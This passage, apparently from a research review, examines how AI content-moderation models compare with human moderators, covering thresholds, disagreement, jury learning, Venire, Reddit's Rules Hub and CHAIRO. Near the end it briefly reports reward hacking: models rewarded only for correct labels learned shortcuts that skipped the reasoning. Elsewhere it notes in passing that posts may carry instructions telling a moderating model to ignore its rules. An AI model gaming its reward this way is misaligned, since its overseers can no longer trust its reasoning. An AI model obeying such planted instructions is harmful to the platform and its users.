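Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, also used Bluesky but took a sample closer to ordinary traffic. They labelled 1,000 random posts themselves and judged 2.7 percent harmful, whereas Bluesky's service had labelled 0.6 percent. The service found about one in eight of the posts they judged harmful and wrongly flagged none. Google's Gemini 3.5 found two thirds of those posts, but nearly half of what it flagged was acceptable by the researchers' standard.

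Here the software was stricter than the working system, which combines automated labels for categories such as nudity with human decisions on rudeness, intolerance and threats. By the researchers' standard, Bluesky missed seven violations in eight, but its own moderators may have seen some of those posts and decided to leave them alone. The figures are equally consistent with having too few staff and with a deliberate preference for avoiding wrongful removals. The random sample also contained only about 27 harmful posts, so a few different judgements would change the result noticeably.

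*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) reports a test by staff at Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid unsuitable videos. On 1,500 real videos, professional reviewers scored 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, and the best model scored 0.91. The models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may well have closed the gap. The comparison also favoured the reviewers, because a senior colleague assessed them by checking a sample of their finished work, and it is easier to accept a plausible decision than to reach the same one independently.

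The models also tended to make different mistakes. GPT-4o missed more violations, with a recall of 0.83 compared with 0.98 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a larger share of Gemini's flags were wrong, with a precision of 0.84 compared with 0.94 for GPT-4o. Levi and colleagues asked every model the same yes-or-no questions and set no explicit threshold. A company that swaps one model for another may therefore unintentionally change its balance between wrongful removals and missed violations.

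Language models did much worse in the Reddit study. Alipour and colleagues gave six models a forum's description, its rules and a comment, asked whether the comment should be approved or removed, and compared the answers with the moderators' final decisions. They scored each model by averaging its F1 scores for the two outcomes. Guessing would score about 0.5, because the sample contained equal numbers of approvals and removals. The best model scored 0.61 on comments that only people had handled and nobody had disputed, and 0.51 on comments where volunteer moderators had disagreed among themselves.

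Much of this disagreement probably comes from missing context. The models saw each comment without the conversation around it, and almost 40 percent of the comments were in the log because moderators had acted on a whole thread. A polite comment might be removed along with its thread, and nothing in the comment itself would show why. A low score on such a test is therefore poor evidence of value misalignment between a model and the moderators.

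Comparing results before and after a company introduces software reveals even less about individual decisions. In 2017 the New York Times began using a model trained on its moderators' past decisions to estimate how likely they were to reject each comment. *Shifting Gatekeeping Practices and Audience Engagement Under AI-Assisted Comment Moderation* (Rajadesingan, 2026) compared published comments from before and after the change on eight measures of quality and found little overall difference. But two systems could publish quite different comments with the same average quality, and the rejected comments were not available to check.

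### When people agree about a comment but not about removing it

The studies above mostly record what each judge decided. Barnoy also records users' reasons, which they picked mainly from a list after each decision. Users explained 38.2 percent of their decisions to publish by saying the comment was not toxic, and another 34.8 percent by saying it was toxic, but not enough to justify removal. They cited free speech or opposition to censorship for a further 7.8 percent.

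In the second group, nearly 2,000 decisions, users objected to the comment but still wanted it to stay. Most users who chose to remove a comment also objected to it. If all 2,910 decisions to remove reflected some objection, then users objected to the comment in about 57 percent of all decisions but wanted it removed in only 34 percent. Asking users only "Is this toxic?" would have made them look much closer to the professionals than they were.

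The reasons don't prove that thresholds differed in every such case. One user may have called a comment toxic because it was rude, while another saw a threat in it. The reason given matched the comment's intended category in only 51 percent of decisions to remove. People may also choose a reason that makes a quick decision look considered. Still, one would expect this pattern if many users gave more weight to wrongful removals than the professionals did.

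In a small parallel from the Bluesky research, two of the researchers examined posts that one model had called rude and another safe. They agreed in 60 percent of cases about which model had better supported its decision from the written policy, but in only 40 percent about which decision was better. This hints that people can agree on what the rules say and still disagree about what to do, though even their agreement on the reasons was only modest.

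### Separating error, missing context and different aims

The three causes of disagreement need different remedies, so a company needs to know which cause it is dealing with. It can distinguish them reasonably well by taking three steps in order.

The company has the same posts reviewed blind, drawing its sample from all four combinations: posts that both sides kept, posts that both removed, posts that only the software removed, and posts that only the moderator removed. Purely random sampling would waste most of the effort on posts that both sides kept. If the software and a moderator each remove five posts in 1,000 and have none in common, they agree on 99 percent of posts, yet their kappa is about zero and they disagree about every removal. After drawing more heavily on disputed posts, the company has to weight the results back to their real proportions before estimating overall agreement.

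Moderators then judge the posts without seeing the decisions of the software, the original moderator or one another. They judge some posts twice, a few weeks apart, to show how often they contradict themselves. Some disagreements disappear because somebody had misread the post. In the Zefr study, a reviewer had failed to put a video about the fictional serial killer Dexter in the category for death and injury. All six models got it right, and the senior reviewer corrected the label. The models can also be wrong, as when all of them put a Japanese video about caffeine addiction under drugs, alcohol and tobacco.

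The software and the moderators judge the posts still in dispute again, this time with the conversation, the article, any explanation from the author, and the full rules with their exceptions. If either side changes its decision, missing context was at least part of the cause of the disagreement. The written rules matter as much as the conversation. Majumdar and colleagues found that models flagged far more posts when they had only short definitions of each label, and that adding detailed rules roughly halved the rate.

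The software must also be able to use the context it receives. *Context-Aware Content Moderation for German Newspaper Comments* (Krejca, Kietreiber and colleagues, 2025) tested this on moderators' decisions at the Austrian newspaper Der Standard. Adding the article's title and topic, and the share of a user's earlier comments that had stayed online, helped small models trained for the task but not GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 is now very old, but with any model, a decision that stays the same after context is added may mean that the software ignored the context. One way to check is to alter a decisive fact, for instance by making a quoted threat the commenter's own, and see whether the score changes.

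One way to measure the disagreement is to compare the moderators' removal thresholds with the software's. Moderators estimate how likely a post is to break the rule, then say how bad it would be to leave up a violation and to remove an acceptable post. The formula from the previous section turns those last two answers into a threshold. The company can read the software's threshold from its settings, after checking that the software's scores behave like real probabilities.

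In an invented example, a comment names a man's employer. The software estimates a 0.45 probability of a violation and publishes the comment because its threshold for removal is 0.60. A moderator who reads only the text estimates 0.80 and removes it. She then learns that the article had already named the employer and lowers her estimate to 0.50, but still wants the comment removed. She considers publishing a violation three times as bad as wrongly removing a comment, so her threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 0.25. The remaining disagreement comes from the thresholds, because swapping the two estimates would change neither decision.

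| | Software's threshold (0.60) | Moderator's threshold (0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Software's estimate (0.45) | Publish | Remove |
| Moderator's estimate with context (0.50) | Publish | Remove |

Changing the threshold reverses the decision and changing the estimate does not, so the remaining disagreement is value misalignment. Before the moderator had the context, her estimate of 0.80 would have led to removal even at the software's threshold. Anyone who skipped the second step would therefore have attributed the dispute at least partly to the facts.

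The weights that moderators say they give to each kind of error are the weakest part of this procedure. Few people have thought about the ratio between these weights, and some will choose numbers that justify the decision they have just made. A better test is to collect the weights on one set of posts and see whether they predict the same moderator's decisions on another. When a rule is vague, the estimate may itself contain a value judgement, so it helps to split the question into parts people can check, such as whether the comment identifies a private person or gives an address.

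Moderators also need a way to give answers that the two costs don't cover. A few of the AOL users who voted to publish suggested downvoting or ignoring the comment instead, and a moderator might prefer a warning label. Contractors who work under quotas should give two sets of costs, one for what they think their employer wants and one for what they think is right. They should be able to do this anonymously. Otherwise the software and the moderators may agree closely simply because both follow the company's instructions.

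## Choosing whose judgement counts and recording it

Moderators often disagree with one another, but comparing software with "the moderators" assumes that they agree. Koshy (2023) tested this assumption on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions they are willing to have challenged. Four of its 19 volunteer moderators judged 134 past comments, two moderators to each comment. They disagreed on 14 percent of the comments, while ordinary users disagreed on 28 percent. The moderators' answers also differed from what the forum had done 26 percent of the time.

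The 14 percent comes from only 134 comments, so it could easily be six points too high or too low. Koshy also chose many comments that users had reported or moderators had removed, which are harder to judge than average. But this forum has detailed written guidelines, so teams without them may well disagree more. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports that moderators on Reddit's science forum disagreed on 23 percent of 222 comments, with a kappa of 0.46.

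Moderators may not notice how often they disagree. Koshy and colleagues interviewed eight Reddit moderators, five of whom thought disagreements were rare. Some of them may have been right, since they had small teams or simple rules. But the moderator from r/ChangeMyView said that moderators seldom know about one another's decisions. Not all moderators want to resolve their disagreements, either. One from a pregnancy support forum said that building consensus is hard and not always worth the effort.

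### Sending contested comments to a panel

Koshy and colleagues built Venire, a layer over Reddit's moderation queue, to find the comments on which a team of moderators would disagree. A forum's log usually holds only one decision per comment, so a model can't learn about disagreements from it directly. Venire's model instead learns to predict individual moderators' decisions, using training examples that pair each logged comment with a code for the moderator who handled it. For a new comment, it predicts what every moderator on the team would do, then calculates the chance that two predictions picked at random would differ. If it predicts that 60 percent of the team would remove the comment, that chance is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5. At 90 percent, it is only 0.18.

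Venire recommends a panel when it predicts that moderators will disagree, but a moderator decides whether to start one. Once a panel starts, the comment stays in the queue until a set number of moderators have voted, and the majority decides. Moderators don't see each other's votes before casting their own.

Koshy and colleagues first tested the idea in a simulation, using a public collection of 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people. One rater, picked at random, made the first decision. A comment that went to a panel got a second opinion and, if the two differed, a third. Sending just over 30 percent of comments to a panel matched the majority of all five raters about as often as sending every comment, when the system chose comments on which the first rater had contradicted the predicted majority. Choosing the comments with the highest predicted disagreement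 hardly improved consistency.

| Split among the five raters | Chance that one rater matches the majority | Chance that a panel of three does |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 100% | 100% |
| 4–1 | 80% | 100% |
| 3–2 | 60% | 70% |

A panel always outvotes a lone dissenter, but when moderators are evenly split on a comment, a panel does little better than one person. The reason to send such a comment to a panel is to reveal the disagreement, so the team can discuss it and perhaps change the rule.

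The second test was closer to real moderation. Crowdworkers applied r/ChangeMyView's rule against rudeness to 3,280 comments, with one worker judging each comment, as in a moderation log. The system had to send about 60 percent of comments to a panel to get nearly the full benefit. It predicted which comments would be contested with 62 percent accuracy, the same as people asked to make that prediction. This is only slightly better than calling every comment uncontested, which would have been right about 61 percent of the time, because the reported precision and recall imply that about 39 percent of the test comments were contested. The model still chose comments for panels better than chance, but a team using it would hold many unnecessary panels and miss many real disputes.

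Six moderators from other forums then used Venire for about 20 minutes each, thinking aloud as they acted as new r/ChangeMyView moderators. All six started panels when they were unsure. One wondered whether calling somebody a Marxist is an insult, since some people would accept the description. Five said the predictions influenced whether they started a panel, most often because the model disagreed with them. Three said the predictions did not sway their view of a comment.

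That separation may not last in daily use. One participant said that if they were unsure and the model seemed certain, they would probably follow the model. The log would then record the model's prediction as a moderator's decision, and a later model trained on that log would learn from the prediction. Koshy and colleagues acknowledge that people can be biased without realising it, and they had not yet tried Venire in a working forum.

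### What a majority label leaves out

Teams that do collect several decisions on a comment often reduce them to one label before training. Suppose five moderators vote on two comments. All five want to remove comment A, but only three want to remove comment B. The majority label for both is "remove", written as 1.

During training, the model gives each comment a probability p of removal, and a standard measure of its error on a comment labelled 1 is −ln p. If p is 0.6 for both comments, the error is 0.51 for both, and training pushes both scores towards 1 equally hard, even though one vote was 5–0 and the other 3–2. If the company instead uses the share of votes as the label, comment B's label is 0.6 and its error becomes −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p). This is smallest when p is 0.6, so training leaves B's score at 0.6.

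| | Comment A (5–0) | Comment B (3–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 1 | 1 |
| Score that training aims for | 1 | 1 |
| Vote share as label | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Score that training aims for | 1 | 0.6 |

The difference can change decisions. At a threshold of 0.67, a model that had learned the vote shares would remove A and keep B, while one that had learned the majority labels would remove both. In practice a model trains on many comments, and its scores reflect some uncertainty when similar comments have different labels, but majority labels still exaggerate the team's certainty. If each moderator has a 60 percent chance of removing a certain kind of comment, a majority of five will remove it 68 percent of the time. If each has an 80 percent chance, the majority will remove it 94 percent of the time.

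The loss is worse when the same people are always in the minority. Suppose two of the five moderators belong to a group that has reclaimed a slur, and they vote to keep every friendly use of it while the other three vote to remove it. After 50 such comments, the two have cast 100 votes to keep, and none of those votes appear in the training data. Vote shares would preserve the number of votes but not who cast them, so a 3–2 split over a reclaimed slur would look the same as a 3–2 split over a bad joke. A log with one decision per comment is even less reliable, because on a 3–2 comment there is a two in five chance that the recorded decision is the minority's.

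### Saying openly whose votes count

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) proposed that whoever runs a classifier should choose whose judgement it follows and state that choice. They used the same 107,620 comments as Venire's first test, in a dataset that also records details such as each rater's gender, race and politics. Their model predicts how each rater would score a new comment, from 0 for not toxic to 4 for extremely toxic.

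The operator then fills the seats of a jury, typically twelve, with particular raters or with descriptions such as "a Black woman". The system draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted scores within each one, and takes the median of those averages as the verdict. The operator can also see how many of the juries would have decided differently, and the smallest change of seats that would reverse the verdict. Suppose the system labels a comment toxic if the average is above 1, and predicts a score of 0.7 from every juror in one group and 1.5 from every juror in another. If the second group has four seats, the average is 0.97 and the comment stays up, but a fifth seat raises the average to 1.03 and the comment comes down.

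Gordon and colleagues asked 18 volunteer moderators, mostly from the chat platform Discord, to design juries for an imaginary platform, and analysed 16 of the juries. The share of non-white members on these juries was 2.9 times the share among the original raters. The juries' decisions differed from a standard classifier's in 13.6 percent of cases on average. The standard classifier's scores differed from the chosen jurors' actual ratings by an average of 1.05 points, compared with 0.62 for the new model.

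The 13.6 percent figure measures how many outcomes changed, and whether the changes were improvements depends on whom one asks. On the comments whose outcome changed, pairs of raters disagreed 46 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent that coin tosses would produce. Almost any decision on such comments will therefore seem wrong to a large share of people. The operator gains the ability to choose which people those are, and to defend the choice.

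Demographic groups are a crude way to choose whose judgement counts. Across all raters, the standard classifier's average error was 0.90. A version of the new model given only the raters' groups reduced this to 0.81, and adding the individual raters reduced it to 0.61. About two thirds of the improvement came from what was particular to each person. For a forum with 19 moderators, it makes more sense to model each moderator than to sort them into categories.

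Gordon and colleagues also warn that an operator can choose a biased jury, on purpose or by accident, that the method needs private information about raters, and that a platform might blame its jury for decisions that remain the platform's responsibility. They recommend publishing the jury's composition. The jurors also never meet. A real juror might change her mind after another explained what a phrase means, but the model can only predict what she would have said alone.

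Later systems return more of the decision to people. Venire predicts individual moderators' judgements in much the same way, but uses the predictions to decide when to ask them. Koshy and colleagues also describe a tool that Wikipedia editors use to build their own test sets for AI systems. When editors disagree about an item, the tool prioritises it for further ratings.

None of these methods settles who should choose, but moderation teams already have informal answers. One moderator interviewed by Koshy and colleagues thought that whoever does most of the work should make the decisions, partly because that person knows the forum best. Another team tries to back its members' decisions even when others might disagree. A company that trains a model on a forum's log unintentionally follows the first view, because the busiest moderator supplies the most examples.

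### Five ways to record a judgement

Once a team has decided whose judgement counts, it needs to record that judgement in a form that another person or a model can use. The table uses invented entries to show how a team might record a decision to keep the comment that called somebody a Marxist.

| Form | Example | What it keeps | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "Keep" | The outcome | Almost no time, but the reason and any doubt are lost |
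| Label with reasons | "Keep: a political description is not an insult in itself" | The consideration the moderator gives | Extra time on every decision, and the reason may be an afterthought |
| Precedent case | The comment, its thread, the votes and the discussion | Context and dissent | Storing people's posts, and judging which new cases are similar |
| Written rubric | "Is it aimed at another user? Would that user reject the description?" | Questions that everyone can apply | Long discussions to write it, and regular revision |
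| Exception list | "Political descriptions are allowed in the election thread" | The places where a rule stops applying | Regular pruning, and the purpose of an exception is easily forgotten |

Moderators often already give reasons for their decisions. On r/ChangeMyView, they typically post a public explanation when they remove a comment. They have less cause to explain why they left one up, so the record probably contains more reasons for removing comments than for keeping them. Lucas (2019), in *Understanding prediction of low-quality comments in online science discourse*, collected moderators' decisions and reasons for removal on Reddit's science forum, and used the moderators' input to interpret models that predict which comments are acceptable.

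Precedents can help show what a short rule means. Wang (2024), in *Social Media Content Moderation*, built a model that compares a new post with past decisions. For each of a community's rules, it finds the ten most relevant posts that moderators had acted on and the ten most relevant that they had left alone, and compares the new post with both sets. A person could use the same examples, since it is often easier to see which of two old cases a new one resembles than to interpret a word like "hostile".

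A rubric, which can also serve to train or grade a model, makes a standard easier to criticise and to apply consistently. But written rules can convey how strict moderators are without conveying which comments they would remove. Koshy surveyed 798 users of r/ChangeMyView, who first guessed what the moderators would do with a set of reported comments. Users expected the moderators to remove 39 percent of the comments reported for failing to challenge the original post, but the moderators had removed 80 percent. Users then read the forum's rules and said which comments broke them. The share they marked as violations was much closer to the real removal rate, but their answers matched the particular comments that moderators had removed hardly any better than before. Users saw only the short public rules, and the forum's detailed guidelines might do better.

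### Drawing out what moderators know

Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Intelligence Online*, looked for the knowledge that such rules leave out. The study was a joint project of ReD Associates, a research consultancy, and Jigsaw, the Google unit that developed Perspective. The researchers joined 13 communities on Reddit, Discord, Slack, Mastodon and Bluesky, and spent two to four hours with each of 26 moderators and 13 ordinary members.

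The researchers used four exercises because moderators who were asked directly tended to give tidy answers about civility and respect for the rules. They watched discussions in moderators' private channels, where teams negotiate difficult decisions. They also had moderators talk through a particular decision step by step, map how they had learned the job, and compare the official rules with what the community actually did.

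In a Discord community about UFOs, the moderators said they allowed no personal attacks or spamming. The researchers then found a channel for resolving conflicts where members insulted and spammed one another, sometimes for hours. The moderators allowed this but still removed racist slurs and bullying. Software that applied the official rules everywhere would shut the channel down, but exempting the channel would let the slurs through. All 13 communities in the study had some outlet like this. For instance, one forum that banned self-promotion allowed it on "Promo Friday".

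Other decisions depended on what a moderator expected to happen next. A long-standing member of a large Reddit forum wrote "snitches get stitches" in a heated thread. A senior moderator could see that the member did not mean to start violence, but had seen the phrase inflame arguments before and removed the comment without a warning. On a forum about gender and identity, a long personal story included the words "I'm a real woman", which could be a statement about the writer or a jab at trans women. The moderator looked up the writer's history, found activity in anti-trans forums, and removed the comment and the writer from the forum. An identical comment from somebody else might have stayed up. Abonizio and colleagues treat such checks as ordinary practice, though judging people by the forums they visit can lead to mistakes.

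The study also found that two moderators with the same evidence could reach different conclusions depending on their standing in the community. Researchers doing fieldwork therefore still have to choose whose judgement to record, because a researcher who shadows only the senior moderator will write down that moderator's version of the rules.

### Can a model learn what nobody can write down?

Abonizio and colleagues draw on two thinkers who doubted that written instructions can capture skilled work. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can tell, and called such knowledge tacit. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued that formal plans only partly account for what people do in real situations. By the same argument, every moderation rule needs somebody to judge whether it fits the case. Under the r/ChangeMyView guidelines, for example, moderators consider whether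 a comment is excessively passive-aggressive. A team could define "excessively" in a further rule, but that rule would also contain words that need judgement, so at some point moderators have to recognise a case without another rule to guide them.

Moderators can explain their decisions. The one who removed "snitches get stitches" gave a clear reason, but that reason doesn't determine what to do with the next ambiguous phrase, posted in a different thread by a newer member.

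But a model may not need the rule. People learn to recognise a sarcastic tone from examples, without a definition, and a model trained on enough decisions might do the same. There is some evidence for this. When Koshy and colleagues trained Venire on r/ChangeMyView's real log, it predicted 75 percent of the moderators' decisions on 200 further comments, and one participant called it "a distilled version of past moderation decisions". Wang tested the model that compares posts with precedents on about 15,000 Reddit posts about fashion, games, health and sport. Its accuracy fell by 8 to 10 percentage points without the part that learned from moderators' past decisions.

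These results show that past decisions help, but they don't fully support the reply. Wang's model selects precedents by how closely their wording matches a written rule, so it may be learning only what the rule means in ordinary cases, and none of what moderators would struggle to put into words. A quarter of the decisions in the Venire test also remained unexplained, and those may be the ones that took the most judgement.

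A model can't learn from facts it never receives. If it sees the words "I'm a real woman" but not the writer's history, and moderators have removed the comment once and kept it once, the two decisions look like random noise. More examples would not help unless the log included what the moderator looked at, such as the thread, the profile and any earlier warnings. The model would also learn from decisions that moderators made only to meet a quota or satisfy a superior.

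The argument about tacit knowledge is therefore a convincing reason not to expect a complete rulebook, but software may still be able to imitate much of what moderators do. Abonizio and colleagues ask whether models that do this should follow the published rules or the norms that moderators actually enforce. A model trained on moderators' decisions will match their judgement more closely, but it may hold users to standards they cannot look up.

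Sometimes the team can close that gap by adding a written rule. The UFO community could announce that its conflict channel allows insults but not slurs, which both its members and its software could follow. A rule like that wouldn't work for "snitches get stitches", because the same words might be harmless in a calmer thread. The best record of that decision is probably the comment itself, kept with its thread, the moderator's reason and the names of any team members who would have left it up.

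## Putting moderators' judgement into a model

The simplest way to put a team's recorded judgement into a language model is to give the model only the team's written rules. Other methods add moderators' past decisions, either by showing the model a few of them alongside a new post or by training the model on them. The less the team supplies, the more the model relies on its general training, which was not specific to that team.

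### Giving the model the rules

In policy-as-prompt, someone writes a prompt containing an instruction, the rules, the post and the permitted answers, and the model picks one answer. This method needs no past decisions, and staff can change the policy by editing the prompt. Training a classifier, the older method, takes much longer because reviewers must first label thousands of posts.

Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-as-Prompt* that in the older method, which trains a model on reviewers' labels, thousands of other labels largely outweigh one reviewer's misreading of a guideline. A prompt lacks this protection. It must spell out any distinction that moderators care about, or the model will default to its existing interpretation of a word like "hostile".

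Palla and colleagues, who work at Spotify, tested how much a policy's wording affects a model's moderation decisions. Moderators from a large music platform helped them label 2,115 user requests for playlists as acceptable or as belonging to a category such as hate or self-harm. GPT-4o-mini then sorted the requests several times, using the same policy written in different styles. It was right 78.90 percent of the time with a version that had altered punctuation and 78.97 percent with a concise version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But it sorted some of the requests differently under the two versions.

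Even two prompts that are each right about 79 percent of posts could disagree about as many as 42 percent, if they never made a mistake on the same post. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and rewording a prompt may change fewer of a newer model's decisions. Still, a company that rewords a prompt should run both versions on the same posts and have moderators look at every post whose outcome changes.

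A right answer also doesn't show that the model applied the rules. It might correctly remove a photograph of a wound because it shows blood, without considering the exception for medical education. In *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a test to catch this. They split the published policies of platforms such as Meta and TikTok into 93 small rules and recorded 92 relations between them. For example, an exception for raising awareness may override another rule, and some rules may apply only if a further condition holds, such as the user having posted the image to celebrate violence.

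Lu and colleagues then assembled 2,166 cases, each an image with some text. Some of them lacked information that the right answer depended on, and a good moderator would notice this and ask who the audience was or why the user had posted the image.

Of the ten models tested, the best scored 64.8 out of 100 at identifying how rules relate to one another. The best score for detecting whether a case contained enough information to decide was 64.5, where guessing would earn about 50. A model that fails to detect missing context will make a confident decision on a post that a moderator would have looked into first. Spelling out the rules or telling the models to reason step by step didn't reliably improve the results. The test is easier than moderation in one way, because it leaves out rules that depend on a user's history.

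### Are written rules enough?

*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) is a short workshop paper that uses earlier research to argue for the claim in its title. It reports no experiment of its own, so its case depends on how good its arguments are.

One argument is that moderators don't fully control a model that applies their rules, because its developer's instructions rank above the platform's. In the Bluesky tests, for example, Microsoft's content filter blocked some posts before GPT-5 could judge them. A platform can avoid some of this by running an open model on its own computers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for instance, is designed to apply a policy supplied by whoever uses it. But an open model still has tendencies from its training, and any model that reads posts may read one that contains instructions to ignore the rules.

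Neumann and colleagues worry more about what happens to the moderators. Volunteers learn how a rule works by applying it and arguing about the hard cases, and they use that knowledge when they revise the rule. If a model applies the rules instead, they may gradually lose that knowledge. They may also start to write rules that suit the model. Palla and colleagues raise the same concern, and their experiment gives some reason for it. The most accurate prompts set out the policy in bullet points and sections, so a team that wants good results will be tempted to drop whatever doesn't fit that format. Nobody has yet shown that volunteers lose their skill when a model applies the rules, and a team that still discussed its disputed cases might keep it.

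The third argument is that a language model can't take responsibility for a decision, so it should only assist people or supplement their deliberation. This conclusion seems too strong. A keyword filter can't take responsibility either, and few people would want a moderator to approve every removal of spam. A user whose post is removed needs someone to be responsible for the decision and a person to review it. A platform could provide both and still let a model act first. The argument is more convincing for posts that moderators would have discussed among themselves, because the model then replaces the discussion as well as the decision.

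### Reddit's Rules Hub

Reddit is now giving its volunteer moderators a tool of this kind, Rules Hub, which Horne (2026) describes in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*. It uses language models to judge whether a post or comment goes against the "intent" of a forum's rule, which AutoMod's keyword rules can't do. Moderators still write the rules and choose which ones the tool enforces. For each rule, they decide whether the tool sends suspected violations to their queue, hides them until a moderator has looked, or removes them outright. They can test a rule on older posts before switching it on, and read logs of why the tool acted.

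Whether a tool flags or removes comments determines whose reading of the rule takes effect. If the tool only flags a comment, a moderator can correct a misreading before the author notices anything. If it removes the comment, the model's reading stands until somebody checks the log or the author complains. A forum might sensibly let the tool remove links to shops, which need little interpretation, but only flag comments that may break a rule against hostility.

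The model has to infer a rule's intent from its wording, so it would miss an unwritten exception like the UFO community's channel for insults. Testing the rule on old posts should expose this problem quickly, because the tool would flag many insults that moderators had knowingly left up.

That safeguard depends on having old posts and past decisions to compare Rules Hub with. Reddit is making the tool available first to newly created forums, which have few old posts and hardly any past decisions. More than 700 communities had tested it by August 2026, including some whose moderators belong to Reddit's advisory council. The moderators' willingness to try the tool is little evidence of how often it interpreted a rule as they did.

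Reddit says the tool isn't ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. It has promised not to change any forum's enforcement until it has tested the replacements with moderators, according to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026). Social Media Today expects that wrongful removals may rise as moderators step back from assessing posts directly. Whether they do will probably depend on how many forums choose automatic removal.

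### Showing the model past decisions

A team that has a record of past moderation decisions can include some of them in the prompt. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, measured how much this helps. They tested Jev and Laya, two models that read written instructions as a language model does but return a choice and a probability instead of text. They gave each model the written rules alone, then the same rules plus the five past decisions on the most similar posts. They counted an answer as right only if it identified the rule that the post broke, or correctly indicated that the post broke none.

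| Test | Jev, rules only | Jev, rules and five decisions | Laya, rules only | Laya, rules and five decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large Reddit forums | 52.7% | 65.1% | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| Many Reddit forums | 48.4% | 53.6% | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| Facebook's hate speech policy | 29.4% | 51.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |

In the Reddit tests, half the comments broke no rule, so a model that never found a violation would score 50 percent. Jev scored about the same when given only the written rules. GPT-5.2, a stronger model that OpenAI has since replaced, reached 57.7 percent at best on the second test. In the six large forums, adding past decisions raised the share of violations for which Jev named the right rule from 37 to 62 percent. Jev still cleared acceptable comments about as often as before, so the past decisions did more than make it stricter.

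The smaller gain in the second test may come from worse precedents. In the six large forums, Mazzoni and Failla could search all the other discussions for similar comments, while in the second test they could search only a separate training set. Laya's results show that some models make little use of precedents even when they have them.

Another comparison bears on whether a model can learn a standard that nobody has put into words. Mazzoni and Failla removed the written policy from the Facebook test and replaced the name of every rule with a meaningless code. Jev was given five similar posts with their codes and had to choose a code for a new post. It was right 52.5 percent of the time, far more often than with the full written policy and no examples. The task was easier in one respect, because Jev could only choose one of the codes attached to those five posts or answer that the post broke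 no rule. Even so, the examples gave Jev a good deal of information that the policy's wording had not.

Relying on precedents repeats any faults in the original decisions, but a moderator can at least open the five cases and check whether they resemble the new one.

### CHAIRO: inventing similar cases and writing a rule

Mou and Wu (2026), in *CHAIRO*, train a model to produce the precedents itself. They start with labelled posts and Qwen3-8B, a small open model. For each post, software finds similar labelled posts. Qwen reads the post, its label and the similar cases, and writes an explanation that compares them. Mou and Wu then fine-tune Qwen on these explanations, which means training it further until it produces similar text. Qwen can then make up analogous cases for a post it hasn't seen.

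In the second stage, Qwen generates analogous cases for each training post, and a larger model, QwQ-32B, writes a rule that covers the post and the cases. QwQ-32B then receives all of this along with the correct label, and writes out the reasoning that leads from the rule to the label. In the last stage, Mou and Wu fine-tune Qwen again on the rule, the cases, the reasoning and the label together.

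| Method | F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on explanations without rules | 83.9 |
| Fine-tuning with rules written from one post at a time | 84.7 |
| Finding cases, writing a rule and deciding as separate steps | 86.9 |
| CHAIRO | 89.2 |

On a second collection of posts, CHAIRO scored 68.0, compared with 61.6 for ordinary fine-tuning. Some of these gaps are small, and Mou and Wu give no margins of error. Their results also seem to list the categories in a different order for some methods, so only the averages are safe to compare.

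The analogies appear to matter more than the rules. Without the second round of fine-tuning, which adds the rules, the model still scored 88.0, higher than every alternative in the table. When Mou and Wu used random cases instead of similar ones in the first stage, the score fell to 86.9. This fits the results for Jev, which also gained a lot from a few similar cases.

In Mou and Wu's evaluation, three annotators with moderation experience compared 100 pairs of rules and preferred CHAIRO's in 85 percent of cases. Another model's score rose from 74.3 to 88.7 when given CHAIRO's rules, which Mou and Wu take as evidence that the rules transfer well.

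CHAIRO's own example gives some reason for doubt. A post says that, by exam standards, discriminating against people with low scores isn't discrimination. CHAIRO's rule for it reads, "This example indirectly constitutes discrimination against a specific group due to unfair treatment." This is a verdict on one post, and a moderator couldn't apply it to another. If many of the rules are like this, the other model may have done well because the rules contained the answer, and the annotators may have liked the rules partly for the same reason.

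Another problem is that each training example gives the rule first, then the analogous cases, then the reasoning. Because a language model writes its output in order, CHAIRO states the rule for a new post before writing the cases that are supposed to support the rule. The cases are also invented, so there may be no earlier decision to show a user who appeals.

Mou and Wu also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. They rewarded the model only for a correct label, and it soon learned shortcuts that skipped the reasoning. Researchers at Meta had encountered the same problem a few months earlier and tried to solve it.

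### How slowly expert labels arrive

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used three classification tasks drawn from Meta's moderation work. One reason for trying reinforcement learning was a shortage of expert labels, which are decisions by trained reviewers or policy writers that a company treats as the standard for training or testing.

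Liu and colleagues describe how these labels are made. Policy makers label a few hundred examples to set the standard, and policy teams then spend about two months training expert reviewers to follow it. The reviewers produce a few hundred labels a week. Many labels need several rounds of feedback and correction, and each round adds several weeks. Getting from a few hundred labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and costs at least ten times as much, and the policy may well change in that time.

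This process also makes the labels reflect the policy makers' judgement, because reviewers learn to reproduce the policy makers' decisions and others correct them when they don't. If an experienced reviewer thinks the policy makers have misjudged a kind of post, the correction rounds will tend to remove that view from the data, much as taking the majority label does. A model trained on these labels can learn the policy makers' standard, but not where front-line moderators would have departed from it.

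### Rewarding the answer and the reasoning

Supervised training teaches a model to imitate correct outputs. In the Meta study's reinforcement learning, the model instead judges the same post several times. Its prompt contains the policy, the post and some of what a moderator might look up, such as the account's description, country, follower count and recent posts. Each time, the model writes out its reasoning before answering. A scoring system gives each attempt a reward, and training makes attempts with higher rewards more likely.

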